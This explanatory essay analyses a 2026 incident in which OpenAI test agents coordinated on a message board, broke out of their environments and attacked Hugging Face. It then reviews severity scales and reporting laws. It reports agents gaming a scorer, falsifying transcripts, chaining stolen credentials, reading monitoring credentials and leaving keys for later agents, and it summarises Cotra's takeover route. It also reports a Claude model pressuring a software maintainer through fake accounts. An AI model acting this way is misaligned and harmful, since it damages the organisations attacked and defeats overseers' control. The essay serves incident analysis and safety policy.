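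Two investigations describe the events in unusual detail. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 exercises. Each exercise names a software weakness that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it gave some agents enough computing budget to work for days. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed environment without direct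 internet access, but the environments shared one service from which agents could install software packages.

Agents had misused this service before. During training in May, some left notes there for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed late that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to similar activity in an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

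On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon found a shortcut that gave the correct flag for any exercise. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, however, and inferred that an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents' attempts to fool it over the next few days did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

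This effort led agents to attack Hugging Face in search of information about how the scorer worked. The table compares the number of agents taking part with what they controlled.

| Date | Agents taking part | What they had gained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 53 within three hours of the first message | Limited internet access |
| 10 July | More join as OpenAI launches further batches | 14 access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed |
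| 11 July | Activity peaks, with most of the board working on the attack | Internal credentials, then control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 12 July | A large fraction stop at about 01:30 | Administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters |
| 13 July | Far fewer remain, and Hugging Face locks them out | Private source code, and administrator access to OpenAI's package service |
| 19 July | Agents in later test runs, some using a different model | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |

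### Access that led to more access

The break-outs clearly meet the gain test. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base with fuller internet access, and they stored files in someone else's account on another service.

Some agents also gained helpers. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same exercise and a much larger budget. This second agent became the main organiser of the cheating research and, while it was active, issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work that originated with it.

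There is also direct evidence of a loop. The users' keys helped agents obtain Hugging Face's internal credentials. Once agents controlled some of the company's servers, they found more credentials there, including a key to its private network, which they used to reach its private source code. An investigator could recognise this pattern without a growth curve, by tracing how one credential led to the next.

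Success also attracted more agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack when one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Within hours, over 90% were. The newcomers tried more approaches, and one approach gave the agents control of a server that afternoon. This second loop then had little room to grow, because once nine in ten agents on the board had joined, recruiting the rest could add only about a ninth to their number.

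### Were there more agents, or did they have more access?

The number of agents posting on the board grew from one to 53 in the first three hours, doubling about every half hour, but had reached only 76 after six hours. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early growth would have predicted about 2,800.

All these agents were already running when they found the board. Joining it changed what they did but didn't increase the number of agents. Later growth came largely from the new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. These batches resemble the steady arrivals in Cadotte's model, which can keep a population growing even if its members leave few successors.

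Access grew differently, with the agents going in under 13 hours from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level or equally deep access across several clusters. Little counteracted this growth for most of that weekend, so the removal rate was near zero. OpenAI has not published an hourly count of the servers, so a reliable doubling time cannot be calculated.

The events of 12 July help to separate growth in the number of agents from growth in their access. At about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents collected credentials from servers in four regions that afternoon and copied private source code early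 the next day. Their access kept growing after the number of agents fell because they could use what the others had already obtained.

Hugging Face began removing the agents in earnest on 13 July, when it revoked credentials and locked them out. Some agents noticed that their keys no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Freezing the agents' gains therefore stopped the growth at Hugging Face, as the loop test predicts.

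An AI system that looks for suspicious combinations of security signals detected the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. Altered downloads could have spread the intrusion to other organisations.

### What survived each intervention

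OpenAI first intervened on 6 July, when it rebuilt the package service without fully realising what it was dealing with. The old message board disappeared. The first agents in the new tests started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and about 19 hours later, by 16:01 on 8 July, agents had begun a new message board.

Erasing the messages had left the cause in place. OpenAI found that the main model behind the attack had been trained while the first board existed. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common, and training sometimes rewarded them. The model had acquired a tendency to look for such channels, so any new group of its agents could start communicating again without the erased messages.

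The events of 19 July are more worrying. Six days earlier, agents had gained administrator access to the rebuilt package service and left key material and code in a part of it that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found this material and used it to gain administrator access to the service again. That day, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, where they read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

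This is the best evidence that the failure could compound over time. One group's gains gave a later group a head start, even though the groups used different models and the first had mostly stopped running. This resembles the earlier example of a dormant copy on a forgotten server, except that here a set of keys remained after the agents that collected them were shut down.

Still, the agents never became independent of OpenAI. They ran on its computers, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests and shutting down the models. Neither investigation reports that a model's weights left the company. But finding every instance took more than a week, even on machines that OpenAI controlled. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the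 main model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

### Did the number of agents set the ceiling?

Only agents that were already running could join the board, and few of them did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

The number of agents with a reason to look for help set a narrower limit on the board's membership. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, although these made up 22% of the test. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. The board might have stayed small if OpenAI had removed the impossible exercises, or had ten times as many members if OpenAI had launched ten times as many persistent agents with exercises they could not solve. In both cases, OpenAI's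 researchers would have determined how many agents joined.

Agents would have had to start more agents themselves to escape that limit. Neither investigation describes this happening. Agents came closer to being able to do it on 19 July, when they controlled the research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's agents work. But to run more copies, they would also have needed the model's weights and suitable processors, or control of a service that provided both.

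The ceiling on access is much harder to estimate. By the evening of 12 July, the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts, as well as dozens of keys to outside services. Nobody has published a count of the systems they could have opened. Participation was self-limiting, but access was on a compounding path when Hugging Face cut it off, much as WannaCry was when a researcher activated its kill switch. The conclusion about access would change if most of the credentials turned out to give no further access.

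### Did the agents damage the evidence?

The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7%, contain false entries. The false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries by 13 July.

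OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the outside investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both accounts can be true only if those transcripts came from different logs than the ones the graders and monitors see.

The agents' reasoning rarely mentioned hiding anything from people, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a false record still misleads whoever reads it. Agents could also have helped by alerting a person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered doing so, and none that did.

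On 19 July, the agents' growing access became a more direct threat to OpenAI's ability to correct them, because the secrets they read included credentials for its security monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert less than three hours earlier, and OpenAI started to stop the tests that evening. If the agents had tried to disable the tool, a few hours' difference in timing might have mattered a great deal.

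Most of the delay before that alert occurred because the people who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Correction was therefore weak before the agents did anything to weaken it. It was also weak at Knight Capital, where staff did not read the warning emails.

OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to tests like this one. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind, and the next group of agents may do something the monitors are less able to detect.

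Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters rejected the material because it looked like hacking. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and within hours reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

### A narrow goal or a rehearsal?

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and went to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". On this reading, the failure was bounded, because agents whose only goal is to pass a test have no reason to continue once they pass it.

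Much of the later evidence supports this. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it. The main organiser seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when agents found no connection between its systems and the software in their exercises. Some agents also respected limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent complied. Since the correct flag alone would have earned full marks, agents that knew how the scoring worked might have stopped on the first night.

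But agents with a narrow goal still used broad methods. Of the same 100, 66 were also interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own exercises and were collecting whatever access might be useful to the "collective". Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with many different goals would converge on gathering resources. The incident is a real example of this, but it does not show that the tendency is inevitable, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had sometimes mistakenly rewarded it for breaking out of its environment.

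Some agents gave up their own chance of success. Organisers sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. Because agents handed over what they knew before they stopped, the group's projects outlasted every individual agent. This is a reason to treat the group's holdings as a single stock when applying the tests, since most of the agents would look like failed test-takers if judged one at a time.

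By late August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the outside investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She stresses that this is her personal view. Her starting point is the typical cheating known from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass, and July's events felt to her more than halfway from there to a takeover. The figure is not a probability, and she does not mean that the agents nearly took over.

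In the rest of the route Cotra describes, agents first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They bring newer, more capable models into the group and compromise the systems that should detect them. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gains control over how the company develops further models. Governments and armed forces may depend on those models by then. Cotra expects leading agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

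Nobody can check the 50% estimate, because progress towards a takeover has no agreed unit and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken, so the route is more useful than the number. The July agents had a loop, and a different model picked up what they left behind, though investigators have not identified any plan for this. The agents did not have computers outside OpenAI's control, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. They were good at the technical work, but they never had the chance to cover their tracks for months, so July's events are only indirect evidence that they could.

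### What the investigations leave open

OpenAI and METR agreed the scope of the outside investigation. The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether agents had used the same board to attack other targets, or what happened after 13 July. The reuse of the keys on 19 July matters most for judging whether the failure could compound, and OpenAI has provided the only account of it.

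OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

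The investigators' early set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30% of the attack-related messages in OpenAI's check. On a third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, and the investigators now believe they have a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Three people could not read it all in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and taking the attackers' point of view too readily. They did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have.

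### A smaller break-out at the UK AI Security Institute

Wijk and colleagues point out that agents other than OpenAI's have also improvised message boards. But a break-out can be serious with far less growth than the one at Hugging Face. In another test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

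The model used the fake accounts it had gained to try to get malicious code into a project, which might then have passed the code on to its users. That would have been more valuable than the accounts and would have started a loop, but there is no sign that the accounts led to any further access. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, so its restraint did little to keep the failure bounded.

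## Do AI severity scales show whether a failure is growing?

AI severity scales mostly don't show whether a failure is growing, because nearly all published ones grade the harm an incident has caused so far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused little known harm while their access was growing fastest. Some scales also consider how hard a failure is to stop or how the AI system behaved, so they come closer to applying one or two of the six tests. None of them measures how fast the system's control is growing.

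### Grades for a single incident

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI-related harm from experts and the public, and researchers at MIT use a language model to grade them. The MIT Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. In the first version of the system, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model summarised the reports and listed the harms, then graded that list in a separate step. This step left out the commentary in the original reports because that commentary had led to mistakes.

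A list of harms leaves out most of the information needed for the first two tests. If an agent steals $1 million, the list includes the financial loss, but not whether the agent still has the money or what it bought. A stolen password that nobody has used yet may not appear. Coarse severity levels also hide growth. If each level covered a tenfold range, a failure could double three times without moving up a level.

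The MIT Risk Repository warns that grading incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading related incidents together. One of its examples is the chatbot Grok, whose users made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might reach severity level 2 or 3 out of 5, but millions together reach level 4 or 5.

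Grouping incidents corrects the estimate of how large the harm is, but it does not show whether the harm feeds its own growth. The number of Grok images rose because thousands of people kept requesting them, and the existing images did not help Grok make more. An agent that used each stolen password to steal another could produce the same rising total.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses four main terms. An incident has caused harm, and a serious incident has caused grave harm, such as a death. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so yet.

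The OECD's monitor applies these terms to news reports. It classes a fake picture of someone in hospital as an incident because the OECD counts the person's distress as harm that has already occurred. It lists a July 2026 open letter, in which economists warned of job losses from AI, as an "AI hazard" under the heading "Severity". An agent that was doubling its access every day without hurting anyone would get the same label. The definition of a disaster is close to the correction test because it considers people's capacity to cope, but it applies only once the harm is grave.

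### Apollo Research's three grades

Apollo Research's scheme looks more promising because it considers persistence as well as severity. Stix and colleagues define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any process it has already started. Persistence would therefore cover the earlier example of a pathogen that keeps spreading after someone switches off the AI that released it.

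Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for scenarios that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, and found 40 that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They took half of those estimates from existing research on similar events and worked out the rest themselves.

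| Grade | Meaning | Estimated cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded LoC | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict LoC | Greatest possible and permanent damage, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the 12 scenarios, the cheapest of which costs about $30 billion, but it matters for real incidents such as Knight Capital's loss of more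 than $460 million, which falls between the two.

The weakness is in how Stix and colleagues measured the two dimensions. They used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph, and its two coordinates contain only one piece of information. Each coordinate is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

which puts the $1.4 billion boundary at 62 and adds about two points every time the cost doubles. Three very different failures would all have the coordinates (59, 59):

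- **Knight Capital**, which lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.
- **A billing error** that costs $1 million a week and goes unnoticed for almost nine years.
- **A theft** that starts at $1 million and doubles every week, just before the end of its ninth week.

The billing error is far more persistent than Knight's failure, but the graph shows them as equally persistent. On its first day, the theft would be at 41, the same as a single $1 million loss. Less than two weeks later, it would cross into Bounded LoC, while Knight's loss would stay where it was.

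Stix and colleagues use cost in this way partly because it is a standard measure with readily available figures. They also cite research on power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes suggesting that events cost more when they affect more people or affect them more severely. Harm that is harder to interrupt usually lasts longer, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions link longer duration to higher cost. The published scenarios also contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately. They consider the two measures roughly equivalent for the scenarios on their graph, though not in every case, and invite others to find a better method.

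These reasons show that persistence tends to increase harm, but not that severe harm is a sign of persistence. Treating severity as a sign of persistence causes little trouble when sorting imagined catastrophes by their final outcome, because human extinction is both as severe and as persistent as an event can be. It works much worse for an incident in progress, because nobody knows how much harm the incident will do in the end.

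Stix and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost control, and they note that some Deviations could be early signs of something worse. But they set Deviation aside for the rest of their analysis, and a compounding failure that starts small is a Deviation at first. The grade doesn't show which small failures are likely to become more severe.

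### Grades based on what it takes to stop the failure

Gruetzemacher grades an incident by the response it merits. He first separates cases where people can regain control from those where they cannot. He then divides the recoverable cases into accidental ones and adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Each kind has three classes of response.

| Class | How far the response goes | Against an adversary | After an accident |
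|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No wider than one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Restrictions on important infrastructure | Cutting network links, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

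The division between adversaries and accidents is closer to the independence test because it depends on what happens after people intervene. An automatic circuit breaker may be enough to stop an accidental failure, but an adversary can adapt and continue elsewhere.

He also lists five things an AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Investigators can check whether defenders control the ones the system currently relies on. If a system has already spread to home computers, for example, closing data centres may not stop it.

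One of his categories, the self-exfiltration window, describes a stage of growth. In this stage, a capable system has recently escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify, so it is urgent to stop it before it spreads. But the three classes are based on the severity of the incident, so a newly escaped agent that has harmed nobody may seem to merit only Class 0. Defenders could then spend the window deciding whether the harm justifies a stronger response.

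### Grades based on behaviour

The Loss of Control Observatory, which receives UK government funding, grades severity, but its main score measures the strength of the evidence that an AI system schemed or did something similar. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the system's users or developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory's prototype searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations with AI systems. A language model gave each post an evidence score from 0 to 9 and a separate score for harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use these scores to decide which cases to investigate first and warn against reading them as absolute measures of severity.

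Only one of the 698 incidents counted between October 2025 and March 2026 scored as high as 8. In that incident, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software, and the volunteer who maintained it declined. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. This was strong evidence of an agent working around a human decision, but the post gave the agent no money, access or copies. Gomez and colleagues tested their own scheme on what appears to be the same case and gave it the middle of three grades.

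The number of incidents grew from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, equivalent to doubling every 52 days. This was much faster than the 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed the first filter. But these were separate incidents involving different systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and none of these requires one incident to cause the next.

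At the same rate, there would have been about 2,000 incidents in July 2026. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports just over 300, almost double the figure for June. If the counting method stayed the same, the monthly count must have roughly halved between March and June before rising again. A loop would not usually produce that pattern unless something had temporarily suppressed the loop.

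METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives separate scores for overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection. An agent can score high on one and low on the other. Overreach can be a sign of gain, and deception may weaken correction, but neither score shows whether one gain led to another.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include unauthorised resource acquisition among their warning indicators, so their scheme at least considers gain. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026), their think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, applied the scheme to the Hugging Face attack and to similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It rated them all level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5, because the agents acted on real systems and acquired resources without authorisation in every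 case.

A literal reading of the scheme would grade at least some of these cases higher. Level 3 can apply when two indicators appear in the same system. The Institute for Security and Technology found two at Hugging Face, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, and three in the UK case. The grade therefore depends heavily on judgement.

The shared grade also doesn't reflect a difference in how the incidents grew. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model published a software package that ran on 15 outsiders' systems in about an hour. The Institute for Security and Technology does not report that any of those systems spread the package further. At Hugging Face, stolen keys gave access to more keys. Both incidents count as resource acquisition, but only the Hugging Face attack was documented as feeding its own growth.

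The table compares the schemes with the six tests. "Partly" means that a scheme records something relevant without answering the test's question.

| Scheme | Gain | Loop | Net growth | Independence | Ceiling | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Risk Repository | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OECD | No | No | No | No | No | Partly, for disasters |
| Stix and colleagues | No | No | No | In the definition of persistence, but not in the measurement | No | No |
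| Gruetzemacher | No | No | Partly, through speed | Yes | No | Partly |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes | Partly, for self-improvement | Partly, through the frequency of incidents | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Partly, for self-replication | No | Partly |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |

### Three failures graded twice

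Grading the same failures early and late shows how much the missing columns matter. The AI Incident Database's simpler scale suits this exercise because it defines each level in words. Harm is negligible if it is a minor inconvenience, minor if damage is limited, and moderate if it injures people or materially affects financial or other interests. It is severe if a few people die or a region or country is significantly disrupted. From minor upwards, the scale counts near misses as well as actual harm.

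The duration for Hugging Face runs from when agents could first run commands on one of the company's servers to 13 July, when the company locked them out.

| Failure | Known harm after one hour | Grade | Known harm at the end | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A loss of hundreds of millions of dollars | Moderate | More than $460 million | Moderate |
| Slammer | Congested networks | Minor | Cancelled flights, failed cash machines and disrupted emergency call terminals | Severe |
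| Hugging Face | Intruders on a server | Negligible | Commands run on 41 servers, four private code repositories copied | Moderate |

These grades are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably move several by one level. Apollo's scheme would distinguish even less, because Knight's failure would be a Deviation at both times, and the Hugging Face attack almost certainly would be too.

After one hour, Knight had the highest harm grade and Hugging Face the lowest. That is the wrong order for deciding where to send help, because Knight's router had stopped making unwanted trades 15 minutes earlier and Slammer had already infected nearly every machine it could reach. Only the Hugging Face agents still had most of their growth to come.

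### Adding a grade for growth

Gomez and colleagues considered making speed of spread a separate criterion, but decided that it affects how urgent a case is and does not determine whether to escalate it. For continuous harms, they argue that the most useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They say no AI framework uses such a trigger yet.

That would be an improvement, but a trigger based on harm would still miss an agent that quietly invests what it has stolen. A second grade for growth should therefore track the stock the agent controls. No standard version of this grade exists, but the growth equation suggests recording the doubling time, the removal rate and the ceiling alongside the harm.

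If X is the stock now, T its doubling time, D the time defenders need to respond and L the ceiling, then the stock they will face is roughly

the smaller of L and X × 2^(D/T)

If a theft of $1 million doubles every week and the response takes three weeks, the projected loss is $8 million. If the thief can reach only $5 million, the projection is $5 million. The formula doesn't account for growth slowing near that ceiling, so it slightly overestimates the loss there.

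The doubling time already reflects the removal rate, but the removal rate still matters because groups with the same doubling time can require different plans. Suppose two groups of agents both double about every seven days. The first gains 20% a day and loses 10%, while the second gains 60% and loses 50%. If the defenders stop removing agents, the first group doubles every 3.5 days and the second every 28 hours. If they double their removal rate, the first group stops growing and the second shrinks rapidly.

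Here is how the three failures look with the second grade added:

| Failure and time | Doubling time | Removal rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, one hour | None | Not needed, because the trading has stopped | Already reached |
| Slammer, one minute | 8.5 seconds | Near zero | Vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 |
| Slammer, one hour | None | Low | Already reached |
| Hugging Face, one hour | Unknown, but a loop exists | Near zero | Unknown |
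| Hugging Face, after the lock-out | Unknown | High at Hugging Face, near zero for keys left at OpenAI | Unknown |

The order of priority after one hour is now reversed. Hugging Face comes first because the attack has a loop, nobody is removing the agents, and nobody knows what their keys can access. Knight still needs help with its losses, but a faster response can no longer stop them from growing.

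Even an hourly grade would have come too late for Slammer. Starting from a single machine, the worm would have doubled about seven times in the first minute and controlled around 130 machines. Nine minutes later, it had nearly all the vulnerable machines. A growth grade could have helped only if someone had worked it out in advance and connected it to an automatic defence.

The last row may be the most useful. On 13 July, a grade based on harm would have supported closing the case, since the intruders were gone and the damage was moderate. The growth grade would have stayed at "unknown" until someone checked what the agents had left behind. That check might have found the keys in OpenAI's package service before other agents used them six days later.

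This grade relies partly on hindsight. After the first hour, neither company knew enough to fill in the table, and Hugging Face's staff could not see OpenAI's package service. Assigning the grade then would have required the companies to share what they knew.

### What uncertain growth grades would cost

People disagree about severity even when the harm has already happened. MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers could easily agree even less about how much a failure will grow.

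Small errors in a growth rate also become large errors in a projection. A stock estimated to double every seven days would grow 16-fold in four weeks. If the true doubling time is ten days, it will grow about 7-fold, and if it is five days, nearly 50-fold. Assessors should therefore give a range and say whether it comes from a few early totals or from knowledge of how the failure works. Early totals are less reliable because they tend to exaggerate growth.

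Narrow factual questions may be easier to agree on. Two reviewers used the Observatory's detailed instructions to score 52 posts for evidence of scheming, and their agreement was 0.70. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from the MIT test, which used different incidents and questions. But asking whether one stolen password led to another is closer to asking about evidence than about severity, which is a reason to grade the loop before the doubling time.

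False alarms would still be common if compounding failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents compound, and assessors correctly flag 18 of them but also flag 10% of the bounded ones. They would flag 116 incidents, and 98 of those would be false alarms, about five for every real case. Stix and colleagues worry that raising alarms over minor events would make people sceptical of loss of control in general, and this many false alarms could have that effect.

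Whether the alarms are worth acting on depends on what the response costs. If each compounding failure would cost $10 million and freezing a system's accounts and keys costs $100,000, responding to all 116 alarms costs $11.6 million and prevents up to $180 million in losses. If the response is instead a $5 million network shutdown, responding to all of them costs $580 million. A doubtful growth grade can therefore justify the freeze but not the shutdown. Gruetzemacher reasons similarly about the most extreme measures, considering automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false positive would be so destructive.

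Ignoring uncertain growth also does harm, which is harder to see because nobody reports a freeze that should have happened but didn't. Over time, people can also come to read "unknown" as "none". Assessors could prevent this by giving every growth grade an expiry date, based on the fastest doubling time they consider plausible. If a stock might double every two days, a week-old grade could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

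## Do reporting rules catch a growing failure before the harm is large?

Most AI reporting rules apply only after someone has suffered serious harm, so they would usually miss a growing failure while it is small. A reporting trigger requires a particular company to tell a particular authority by a deadline when a defined event happens, whereas a severity scale only grades an event and doesn't require anyone to act. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the US standards agency, similarly defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body.

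Some reporting triggers depend on the size of the harm, for example by requiring a report when damage exceeds a set amount. Others, like a smoke alarm, respond to a sign of danger and don't require an estimate of the damage.

### What has to happen before a company must report

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI break-outs, so the main US reporting duties come from three states. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

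| Rule | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | In most cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | In most cases | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | In most cases | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
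| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | As above | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most severe or widespread cases | Planned for August 2026, possibly later |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the state deadlines, and *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software developers, gives those for high-risk systems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes Article 55's wording for general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission said reporting for high-risk systems would start in August 2026. That date may have moved, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that another duty for such systems now applies only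 from December 2027.

Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 to mean that even the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law also sets thresholds for mass harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a company had to report a theft only once the total passed $1 billion. The theft that starts at $1 million and doubles every week would take ten weeks to reach that point, and would total about $4.5 billion by the end of a 15-day reporting deadline.

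Gomez and colleagues found only one clause in SB 53 or the EU Act that clearly requires a report without confirmed harm, and it covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert controls". California's 24-hour deadline can also apply before anyone is injured, but only if the danger is imminent, and an agent that quietly collects passwords puts nobody in imminent danger.

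The EU definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting by providers of high-risk systems as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Such reports can warn about the next case of the same kind, but the warning comes late for a failure that is still growing.

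### Did the break-outs of 2026 meet these definitions?

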